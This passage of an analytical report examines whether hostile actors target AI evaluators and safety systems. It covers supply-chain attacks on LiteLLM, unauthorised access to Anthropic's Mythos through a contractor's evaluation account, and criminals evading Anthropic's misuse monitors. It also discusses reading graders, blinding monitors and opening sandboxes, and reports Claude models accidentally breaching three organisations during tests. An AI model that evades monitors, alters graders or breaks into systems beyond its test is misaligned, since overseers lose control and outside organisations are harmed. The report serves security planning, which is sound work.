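There is little evidence about who sent the emails. Researchers at Cisco Talos, another security group, had concluded that Chinese speakers operated the malware, and Proofpoint found the same traces of language in the sender's earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution and could not tie the emails to a particular state objective with high confidence. The operators' language also doesn't show who they worked for, since they could have been criminals or contractors.

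The recipients' identities matter more for the target test than the sender's. Proofpoint called them AI experts, which could mean safety researchers or engineers who train models. If every recipient had worked on evaluations, the campaign would be the best evidence so far that someone had singled out evaluation staff. Without their job titles, it shows only that an attacker was willing to pick out a few people at one developer.

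### From a poisoned software library to an unreleased model

The supply-chain attacks of spring 2026 began in March, when hackers distributed a malicious version of LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The companies they reached included Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to help train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

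Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* links the poisoned library to a group called TeamPCP. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, separately claimed responsibility for the breach and posted samples of what it said was the stolen data, including workplace messages, support tickets and two videos that seemed to show Mercor's AI systems talking with its contractors. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the theft may have exposed the methods developers use to train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

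The thieves seem to have wanted money. *AISN #71*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that they auctioned the data and that, according to a person familiar with the matter, Mercor paid a ransom. It also reports that Google's threat analysts blamed hackers linked to North Korea for one of the largest attacks in the same wave. Nobody has reported that the thieves looked for test questions or safety findings. But a company that recruits experts to write training material could easily recruit them to write test questions too, so thieves who only wanted money could still compromise a secret test by selling its questions.

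*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the malicious versions of the LiteLLM library might have exposed the passwords and access keys of more than 2,500 organisations. An attacker who reaches that many at once probably did not choose any of them for its safety work. But evaluators are likely to use such a library because they have to connect the same test to models from several developers.

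LiteLLM was compromised for a second time in October. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), its maintainers had accidentally published a master key in May and removed the file, but did not revoke the key. An unidentified attacker used the key to take over the project's code and distribute a version that stole passwords. That version was online for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models those accounts could access.

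Access to AI models is now worth stealing in its own right. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole AI access keys during several intrusions and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An evaluator's account may be more attractive than an ordinary customer's because it may give access to a model that the public can't yet use. Criminals therefore have a reason to attack evaluators that is unrelated to test results, and an evaluator whose account is stolen may not be able to tell that the thieves wanted only the access and not its findings.

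On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed where the model was from Anthropic's past habits, which hackers had learned from the data stolen at Mercor. The thieves had taken that data for ransom a few weeks earlier.

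This incident comes closer to meeting the target test than any other in the table because of the contractor's job. According to a passage from Bloomberg's original story, quoted in a forum post by Tymoteusz, the contractor had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluating them, granted by a company for which the contractor had evaluated those models. An account that existed for testing therefore helped outsiders reach a model that Anthropic had withheld on safety grounds.

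But the group doesn't seem to have been interested in the tests. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group's members belonged to a Discord channel that sought information about unreleased models, and they used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

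The case has a weak link to a safety commitment, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos for safety reasons and the group gained access on the day the company announced the restriction. The restriction may have made the model more tempting, but the group's interest in unreleased models generally suggests that it would have tried anyway. Nobody has reported that the group wanted to change Anthropic's release decision.

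*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analyst's essay, rates the security of leading developers at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Yet amateurs gained access to Mythos with one contractor's login and some guesswork. Both can be true if SL3 describes the developer's own network and the contractor's environment was weaker. In that case, an attacker might need far less skill than the developer's rating implies to obtain evaluation records, if a contractor held copies.

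### Hostile users and Claude's safeguards

Attacks on safeguards are common if the term includes attempts to make a model do something forbidden. Anthropic reports that "sophisticated and persistent threat actors continuously test our safeguards" and try to get around the measures that detect misuse. Its report covers operations by suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator, whom Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, used Claude to rebuild his malware whenever a security product recognised it.

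Some of these people were certainly hostile, and the monitors they tried to evade are part of Anthropic's safety infrastructure. But they wanted to use the model for espionage or fraud, and the monitors were an obstacle to that. An attempt to slip past a monitor unnoticed does not change Anthropic's assessment of a model's risks, but evasion that succeeded for long enough could make the model look safer than it is, because the company counts only the misuse it catches. Nobody has reported an operation intended to create that false impression.

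The case shows that skilled, hostile people already study how a developer's monitors behave. Someone who wanted to trigger false alarms in a monitor, or blind it before a release review, could use much of the same knowledge.

### The recorded meetings at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI software engineer and Saudi national. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, says the criminal complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code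 or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

Prosecutors said in a filing of 23 November that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, as reported in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said that dozens of these were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which touched on possible trade secrets, and that he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and uploaded at least some to an online storage service. His phone allegedly held a photograph of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership" with another company.

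Prosecutors also allege contacts with the Saudi state. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the government claims a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit the accused staffer for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his whole bond. This is weak evidence of espionage, because a consulate may help a citizen in trouble whatever he has done, and a recruiter may approach a well-qualified engineer for ordinary reasons.

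Alfozan's defence denies that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia and says he has no special or covert ties to its government. In November, Judge Vince Chhabria expressed concern about keeping him in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence for a more serious charge. Another judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. In a motion filed before prosecutors described the audio files, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was still open.

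The recordings overlap with safety decisions at OpenAI. During September, Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, and the company published its guidelines for reinforcement learning and dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If executives discussed any of this in a bugged room, the recordings would contain what someone spying on safety decisions would want. But prosecutors date the recordings to the whole of September, and Altman made his promise towards the middle of the month, so the recording probably began before the promise.

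The disclosed details suggest that Alfozan was interested in something other than safety decisions. Prosecutors say the meetings concerned OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, among other things. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying *Fortune*, reports that he allegedly searched an internal OpenAI tool for meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company. Someone interested in safety decisions would more likely have searched for evaluations or release reviews. But "capabilities" could include test results, so a trial might still change the grade.

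Even if all the prosecutors' allegations are true, the case would be commercial or state espionage that may also have picked up information about safety. Someone who records executives for a month will hear about the company's current worries, which in September 2026 included safety. Such an insider can also learn test results without access to the test cluster, because the people who decide on a release discuss those results aloud.

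In an earlier insider case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in late January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had charged him in 2024 with stealing more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies in China. Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* reports that the files concerned the building blocks of the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. The files had no evident connection to safety.

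### CrowdStrike's 58%

In its *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report*, published on 9 June, the American security company CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) lists five such groups that targeted the technology sector more than any other.

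CrowdStrike's figure excludes intrusions by ordinary criminals, such as the theft at Mercor, and those that CrowdStrike could not attribute to a state. The technology sector presumably includes software and hardware makers and cloud providers, and the few companies that train leading models are a small minority of these. As a private company, CrowdStrike can also count only the intrusions that it detects, investigates or hears about, mostly through its own customers.

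The figure is also a share, and the press accounts give no total. If Chinese groups carried out 58 of 100 such intrusions in one year and 58 of 80 in the next, their share would rise from 58% to 72.5% without any more attacks. In a separate report, CrowdStrike found a 38% rise in China-linked activity during 2025, but that covers every kind of target.

News outlets differed on the motive. eWeek wrote that the intruders appeared to be interested in technology development, intellectual property and access to the victims' customers, as well as AI capabilities. The Washington Times (2026) put AI first, writing that the intruders were "especially seeking access to targeted AI assets". CrowdStrike's statement accused the groups of stealing AI capabilities they could not build quickly enough. The count does not distinguish between motives, so these are all interpretations. The 58% includes intruders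 who enter a software company to reach its customers as well as those looking for model weights.

The 58% figure supports the widely accepted view that states have the means and the inclination to break into technology companies, but it doesn't show how often Chinese groups attack safety teams. Estimating that would require the total number of intrusions, the fraction aimed at AI developers, and the fraction of those in which the intruder sought evaluation material, none of which the figure provides.

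In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means using those models' answers to train their own. China rejected the charge. Like the theft of weights, distillation does not require any influence over safety tests.

### What the public record leaves out

None of the victims in these cases is a specialist evaluator such as METR, Irregular, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining models) or the British government's AI Security Institute. No victims are identified as safety staff, although the phishing emails of 2024 may have reached some. A more thorough search might find such a case, and there are several reasons why an attack might never become public.

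Victims may not notice an intrusion. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations, which the models broke into by accident, had not detected the breach before Anthropic contacted them. A spy would be harder to detect, because those models made no particular effort to hide. Detection is harder still for a small evaluator with few security staff, or when the intruder only reads a draft.

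A victim may also choose not to disclose an attack. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. By the same reasoning, a developer could decide not to disclose the theft of test results. A victim who does disclose an attack may not know the motive. Proofpoint caught the emails and examined the malware but still could not establish the motive with confidence.

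These gaps also make some kinds of attack more likely to be recorded than others. Thieves who want a ransom have to tell the victim what they took, and those who sell data often advertise it, but someone who alters an evaluation score has no reason to reveal it. Theft may therefore predominate in the table partly because thieves are more likely to make themselves known.

Under rough assumptions, the lack of a clear public case of a hostile operation against evaluation systems is fair evidence against a large campaign and almost none against a few attacks. If victims notice half of such operations, disclose half of those they notice, and can establish the motive in a quarter of those they disclose, one operation in sixteen would appear in public as a clear case. These three fractions are invented for illustration. If there had been ten operations, each with the same independent chance of coming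 to light, the probability of seeing no clear case would be (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%. With fifty operations it would be about 4%.

At the start of December 2026, METR's team had been inside Anthropic for less than two months, and most of the autumn's other commitments were under three months old. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion about fifteen months before the *New York Times* reported it. If a developer discovered an attack on its evaluation records in October 2026 and handled it the same way, the public would learn of it around January 2028.

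## Attacks on inspectors, watchdogs and safety systems in other fields

Other fields have clear public cases of hostile operations against bodies that judge others. The best documented case began at the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which administers the world anti-doping code and keeps a database of athletes' test results. On 18 July 2016 a WADA-appointed investigator published the McLaren Report, which described how the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA's executive committee recommended that the organisers of that summer's Rio Olympics and Paralympics exclude the Russian teams.

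### The anti-doping agencies

Most of what is known about what followed comes from the 2018 U.S. indictment of seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency (*United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, Western District of Pennsylvania). On the day the McLaren Report came out, someone began scanning WADA's network for weak points. A week later the hackers flooded its website with traffic, and in early August they tricked about four employees into giving up their passwords. Those accounts probably couldn't open the athlete database, which would explain why two officers then flew to Rio, where anti-doping officials were using hotel Wi-Fi. On 19 August the hackers captured the login of an Olympic official who had access to the database. The first medical files appeared online on 12 September, eight weeks after the report.

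The preparations may have started before the report was published, as one of the officers had made an earlier trip to Rio that began on 10 July, eight days before publication. The report was already expected by then, since WADA had commissioned the investigation in May and the American and Canadian anti-doping agencies were preparing to call for a ban. An attacker worried about an AI evaluation could likewise start work when a developer announces it.

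The stolen files included therapeutic use exemptions, which let athletes take a banned drug for a medical reason. The first athletes exposed were the Americans Simone Biles, Serena Williams and Venus Williams, according to Silicon Republic's *Russian ‘Fancy Bear’ hackers blamed for attack on World Anti-Doping Agency*. The exemptions broke no rule, but the hackers, posing as activists called the Fancy Bears' Hack Team, presented them as proof of doping. They released private information on about 250 athletes and contacted about 186 reporters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. One reporter suggested keywords for searching the stolen material.

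Cyclingnews' *WADA details response to Fancy Bears' hacking* reports that WADA noticed that some of the leaked documents differed from the originals and asked the people affected to report errors. Prosecutors describe changes to the published copies only, so WADA still had accurate records to compare them with. But it could hardly publish an athlete's real medical file to prove that a leaked one was false. An AI evaluator would have the same difficulty if the genuine document contained a developer's trade secrets or details of a dangerous capability.

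Later intrusions were quieter and more like spying on an AI developer's release decision. In January 2017 the hackers got into the computers of at least four officials at the international athletics federation, then called the IAAF. The federation was three weeks away from recommending whether to readmit Russia, which it had suspended in November 2015. The hackers could read files and follow keystrokes and Skype conversations. Around the same time they copied more than 100 documents from the head of anti-doping at FIFA, football's governing body, including FIFA's anti-doping strategy and evidence behind the McLaren findings.

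There is little sign that any of these bodies gave in to the pressure. The IAAF kept Russia suspended, partly because Russian officials would not accept the McLaren Report. WADA's director general said the hacking was "greatly compromising the effort" to restore trust in Russia, so the hacking may have hurt the people it was meant to help. The damage to WADA's reputation is harder to judge, because the doping scandal had already exposed weaknesses in the testing system.

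The indictment is detailed, but its charges are only accusations. It also leaves some doubt about whether the Court of Arbitration for Sport was breached. It lists the court among the organisations whose stolen data appeared online, but the Justice Department notes in its summary that the indictment doesn't allege a successful break-in there.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

In April 2018 the two officers who had gone to Rio travelled to The Hague with two colleagues to target the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning such weapons. The OPCW was then investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in England on 4 March.

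The Dutch defence minister and her intelligence chief described the operation in *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. The four men arrived on 10 April with diplomatic passports. Three days later they parked a hired car next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for intercepting Wi-Fi logins. Dutch agents, who had been watching them, stopped the operation that afternoon and escorted them out of the country.

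Nobody knows what the team would have done with the OPCW's files, or whether a theft would have influenced its inspectors. Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW* reports that Dutch officials said it wasn't clear whether the operation was connected to the Skripal inquiry. If it was, the attack probably wasn't revenge for a finding, because the men flew in a day or so before the OPCW sent out its statements on the poisoning. They were more likely trying to spy on the inquiry while it was under way.

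The men had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one of them had researched a laboratory in the Swiss town of Spiez. According to the Pennsylvania indictment, this laboratory analysed the nerve agent for the OPCW. Anyone who wanted to learn the result early, or to cast doubt on it, could target the laboratory instead of the OPCW's headquarters. Similarly, when an AI developer sends parts of its testing to specialist contractors, an attacker can target the contractors instead of the developer.

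The Dutch waited almost six months to disclose the operation, so that the announcement would coincide with the American charges. On the same day, OPCW (2018) acknowledged that it had seen more cyber activity against it since early that year.

### Hackers for hire

Private groups have faced similar operations after accusing companies of wrongdoing. *Dark Basin* (2020), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a hacking group with thousands of targets on six continents and links it with high confidence to BellTroX, an Indian company. The group's targets included climate campaigners who accused ExxonMobil of hiding what it knew about global warming. It also targeted journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) who were investigating Wirecard, a German payments company.

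The climate campaigners met privately in New York in January 2016 to discuss holding ExxonMobil to account. About a month later, Kert Davies, who had attended, began to receive fake messages from social networks, and he and some colleagues clicked the links, according to Grist's *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*. In April, two news outlets published details from an email about the meeting. All but two of the email's recipients were on Dark Basin's list of targets.

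Citizen Lab found that the timing of the attacks also matched legal events involving ExxonMobil. It saw no phishing for more than a year after March 2016. The messages resumed when New York's attorney general alleged in June 2017 that the company might have made misleading statements, and increased shortly before New York City sued it in January 2018. The sample came from searches of the victims' inboxes, so it would miss any messages they had deleted.

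Grist reports that ExxonMobil used the leaked email in court, quoting the meeting's agenda to argue that activists were conspiring against it. The document was genuine and newspapers had already published it, so using it seemed more legitimate than using stolen material usually does. A company under investigation could use an evaluator's private emails in the same way, for instance to argue that the evaluator had reached its conclusions before testing began.

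Nobody has proved who paid for the hacking. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator who managed the hackers, pleaded guilty and was sentenced in November 2023 to 80 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*. His clients paid him more than $4.8 million over nearly five years. A second investigator, Amit Forlit, lost an extradition fight and arrived in the United States at the start of April 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). He has pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial in October, according to the *New York Times* story excerpted in SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026).

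Prosecutors allege that a Washington lobbying firm working for a large Texas oil company hired Forlit to discredit people involved in climate lawsuits, according to WBHM's *Private eye accused of hacking American climate activists loses U.K. extradition fight*. In court papers, Forlit named the firm as DCI Group, which has long worked for ExxonMobil. Both companies deny any involvement. If the allegation is true, two intermediaries separated the oil company from the hackers, and investigators took years to get past the first.

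The attacks frightened the campaigners and made them more guarded with each other, but did not make them drop the cause. Energy Voice noted that ExxonMobil won a court case in December 2019, though nothing suggests that the leak decided the outcome. States and cities are still suing the company.

In the Wirecard case, the critics' private emails appeared on a website in a form they called misleading. Citizen Lab suspected that someone other than the hackers had edited the emails. The leak did not end scrutiny of the company. German police searched Wirecard's offices in June 2020 as part of a criminal investigation into members of its executive board.

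### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023 and detected a break-in about six months later. ICC (2023) described the intrusion as a targeted and sophisticated attack "with the objective of espionage". The intruder may have entered well before the court noticed, possibly even before the warrant was issued.

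Russia had an obvious motive, but so did others. Infosecurity Magazine's *International Criminal Court Reveals Security Breach* noted that many suspects might want to learn about the court's cases and its protected witnesses. Prosecutors were investigating 17 cases, in countries including Uganda, Venezuela and the Philippines. Russian interest in the court began before the warrant. In June 2022 Dutch intelligence stopped a GRU spy with a false Brazilian identity from starting an internship there.

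A month before the International Criminal Court found the intruder, its prosecutor warned that altered data and leaked files could obstruct justice, according to Steinbrecher's *ICC data breach (2023)*. Nobody has reported altered data or leaked files from this break-in. The court was attacked again in June 2025 and did not comment on the motive or on whether the attackers had taken sensitive information, according to The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new ‘sophisticated’ attack*.

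Open pressure has come much closer to changing what the ICC does. UA.News' *РФ вимагає від Нідерландів видати представників МКС* reports that a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in their absence to between three and a half and 15 years in prison. The United States, which objects to the ICC's investigations of American and Israeli officials, imposed sanctions on individual judges and then, in October 2026, on the whole court. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that the ICC has had to replace its Microsoft software and pay some salaries in advance, and that seven countries have announced over the past year that they will leave. Diplomats have discussed ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state, which would affect the case against Putin.

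The court has promised to carry on, and any such change would take until at least December 2027. Still, its experience weakens the assumption that secret interference is the easier way to influence a judge, because a government that can cut a court off from banks and software has less need to hack it.

### The safety controllers at a petrochemical plant

Petrochemical plants use one set of computers to run the process and another, called safety controllers, to shut it down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi plant installed malware, later named TRITON, that could reprogram safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric.

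In March 2022, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. They alleged that the hackers had designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. The malware caused a fault instead, and the controllers shut the plant down twice.

The plant's owner had not judged anyone, so the intruders had no decision to avenge or influence, and their purpose remains unclear. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is a monitor that watches a model and can pause its work. If the monitor failed, the damage would depend, as with a test outage, on whether the model's work stopped, as the plant's did, or continued unmonitored.

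An attacker would have to prepare differently for an AI developer, though. Many plants use the same commercial controllers, so an attacker can buy one and practise on it. A developer's monitors are usually private software that changes often, so they are harder to study from outside, but a strange fault in them also attracts less suspicion.

### How close these bodies are to an AI evaluator

| Aim | Clearest case | Equivalent in AI | Closeness |
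|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on a decision | IAAF, January 2017 | Reading draft findings before a release review | Close, since both decisions have a date and outsiders with a stake in them |
| Discrediting by leak | WADA and ExxonMobil's critics, 2016 | Publishing an evaluator's emails or drafts selectively | Close for outside evaluators, whose influence depends on their reputation |
| Intimidation | Russian criminal cases against ICC officials | Threatening evaluators or their families | Loose, since the best-documented threats were open |
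| Disabling protection | TRITON, 2017 | Blinding a monitor or opening a sandbox | Close in function, unclear in motive |

Intimidation is hard to separate from the other aims, because hacking frightens people whatever its purpose. Citizen Lab found that Dark Basin had targeted campaigners' relatives, including at least one child. The researchers took this as a sign that the hackers were gathering intelligence, although it also looks like a threat. Azari's victims still described the experience as a "psychological assault", according to the Justice Department. An embedded evaluator might likewise become more cautious after an attack that wasn't meant as a warning.

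These cases differ from AI evaluation mainly in who was accused. Russia was a subject of the inquiries at WADA, the OPCW and the ICC, whereas METR's team at Anthropic judges an American company that invited it in. A foreign state has no reputation to defend in that evaluation, so it would lack the motive behind the WADA leak. It could still want the findings for other reasons, as the IAAF and FIFA intrusions suggest. An evaluator that tested a foreign company's model and declared it dangerous would be in much the same position as WADA.

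Dark Basin's targets were more like AI evaluators in one respect, because they too were private groups examining companies. But the climate campaigners were openly hostile to ExxonMobil and had no access to it. A developer that dislikes its evaluator's conclusions can argue about redactions or end the arrangement, both of which are far less risky than hiring criminals. Someone else with money at stake, such as a large investor, would have fewer of these legitimate options.

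### The bodies that nobody attacked

These cases are well known because attacks happened. When an inspectorate issues a harsh finding and isn't attacked, there is no indictment or news story. The known cases therefore don't show how likely an attack is. If hackers attacked five watchdogs over their decisions, the risk would be one in two among ten watchdogs that had made similar decisions, but one in a thousand among 5,000.

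An earlier WADA report, published in November 2015, confirmed widespread Russian doping, and the IAAF suspended Russia's athletics federation within days. The Pennsylvania indictment describes no intrusion at either body during the next eight months, although one of the same officers was involved in phishing employees of Westinghouse, an American nuclear company, that November. An adverse finding alone was apparently not enough to provoke an attack. By July 2016 there was also a deadline, because the Olympics were less than three weeks away and the whole Russian team was at risk. This is weak evidence, because prosecutors include what they can prove and may have left out earlier attempts.

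The International Paralympic Committee banned all Russian athletes from the Rio Paralympics, a tougher decision than that of the International Olympic Committee, which left the choice to each sport. The indictment doesn't name the Paralympic committee as a victim, but that doesn't show that the GRU left it alone. The list of victims is explicitly incomplete, and the hackers also released data that seemed to come from 35 other organisations. They had also broken into the mailbox of an American anti-doping official who served on the Paralympic committee at the time.

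Citizen Lab's evidence includes targets who never noticed or complained about an attack, because it came from the attackers' side. Dark Basin disguised its links with a web-address shortener that numbered them in sequence, so the researchers could recover almost 28,000 of them, many containing a target's email address. The financial sector was the most frequent target in that sample, and some private individuals seem to have been targeted because of a divorce. The hackers appear to have worked on any dispute that a client would pay for, including some that involved watchdogs. The sample still can't show how many watchdogs made powerful enemies without anyone ordering an attack on them.

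A military intelligence agency and hired hackers have both targeted critics and inspectors, sometimes within weeks of a finding and sometimes while an inquiry was still open. These cases are reason to plan for such attacks, but without a proper comparison they can't be used to estimate how often to expect them. To estimate the risk for an AI evaluator, a researcher would have to list bodies that had made damaging findings about a state or a large company, without knowing which had been hacked, and only then look for attacks.

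## What authorised break-ins, security reviews and test accidents show

Whether someone attacks an AI evaluator depends on their motive and on how difficult the attack would be. Attacks in other fields are mainly evidence about motive. The best evidence about difficulty comes from 2026, when security researchers broke into OpenAI and Anthropic with permission, reviewers rated both companies' defences, and models under test accidentally attacked real organisations. These events show how exposed the systems were, but they don't show that anyone hostile intended to attack them.

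Researchers looking for a reward would have broken into OpenAI whether or not a foreign state was planning to do the same, so the break-in is not evidence for or against hostile plans. Exposure still affects the overall risk, because an easy attack is more likely to succeed and is worth trying for a smaller gain.

### Hacktron AI and OpenAI's private code

OpenAI runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. According to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI found a first clue on 23 July 2026 and had internal access in under 72 hours. They began at OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, then took over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One employee had linked Codex to the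 company's private code.

To prove they had reached the private code, the researchers submitted a harmless change request to it and then stopped. They did not study or download any of the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. OpenAI fixed the problem on its side within about 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. It also cancelled the affected logins, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Nobody has reported that the researchers reached model weights, test results or graders.

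A hostile intruder in the same position might have looked for graders. Graders, monitors and sandboxes are software, and a developer may keep their code alongside its other code. Anyone who can read a grader's code can work out what it rewards. Changing the grader would be harder, because companies usually require a second employee to approve a change. Hacktron didn't test whether anyone would have approved one. The intrusion is therefore good evidence that an outsider could have secretly read OpenAI's code, but weak evidence that they could have altered a safety test.

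The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Three people working for three days on that budget is a small operation, roughly the size RAND assigns to opportunistic professionals at SL2. But they were skilled specialists using a version of Claude with looser restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic gives to authorised researchers. A criminal would have needed to get the same help elsewhere.

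The version of Claude also mattered. Hacktron first tried Claude Opus 4.8, which wasn't good enough. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and the researchers were inside OpenAI's code the next day. OpenAI's defences presumably hadn't weakened in that time. A system that withstood an attack may therefore fall to the same attackers once they have a newer model, so any assessment of a developer's security can go out of date when one is released.

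Tom's Hardware and India TV News both say OpenAI responded to Hacktron's report, and neither mentions an earlier alarm. If OpenAI noticed nothing before that report, an intruder who told no one could have stayed for some time.

OpenAI's reward covered only flaws in its own systems, because the forum software fell outside the programme. This exclusion is understandable, since a company can't easily authorise attacks on another company's product, but it gives researchers less reason to examine suppliers' software, which a hostile intruder could still attack.

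### Cathedral and Anthropic's office software

Researchers also got into Anthropic through suppliers' software. Cathedral, a start-up only a few months old, reported its findings in early October under Anthropic's bounty programme, and the *Washington Post* published the story on 26 October. According to Inc. Russia's detailed retelling of the *Post*'s article, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration.

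Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights. The company also said it had seen no sign of anyone else using the same flaws. It switched off the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

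The 12 hours exclude several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent attacking Anthropic's software directly before it turned to other companies' products. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* attributes this failed attempt to human researchers and the successful one to agents. If so, Cathedral changed both the attacker and the target, and weaker software may explain its speed as much as the agents do. The failed attempt is also mild evidence that Anthropic's own software is harder to break into.

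Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Under a June 2026 version of the rules, reports should be detailed enough for Anthropic to reproduce a flaw. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal industry practice, but this doesn't answer the charge that it left things out of its report. A company with only a partial account of an intrusion can't be sure which records the intruder read.

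Anthropic seems to have been better than OpenAI at noticing. Its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived, and the company shut off access "the same day", though it is unclear from the statement whether that was the day of the first alarm or the day of the report. Infobae objected that the agents still had time to reach salaries and transcripts.

An anonymous senior official in the Trump administration said that Cathedral's report had circulated among government agencies and raised national security concerns. If "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the official said, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is a fair inference about the office systems Cathedral reached. But Cathedral obtained no code or weights, so the inference is weaker for the technology itself, which the official compared in importance to nuclear weapons.

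Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings for the *Post*. He thought they were serious and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software much better. Heath Mullins of the security company ExtraHop called the case an example of exposure to supply-chain attacks, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*.

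Cathedral has close ties to the Trump administration. Its founders worked for DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and one of them, Gavin Kliger, later became the Pentagon's chief data officer. Three federal agencies have recently given the company cybersecurity contracts, and it helps the administration model attacks involving AI. Its board includes the investors Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, who have supported Trump. The administration has been in dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Anthropic's models. None of this shows why Cathedral chose to test Anthropic. Anthropic itself confirmed which kinds of system the agents had entered.

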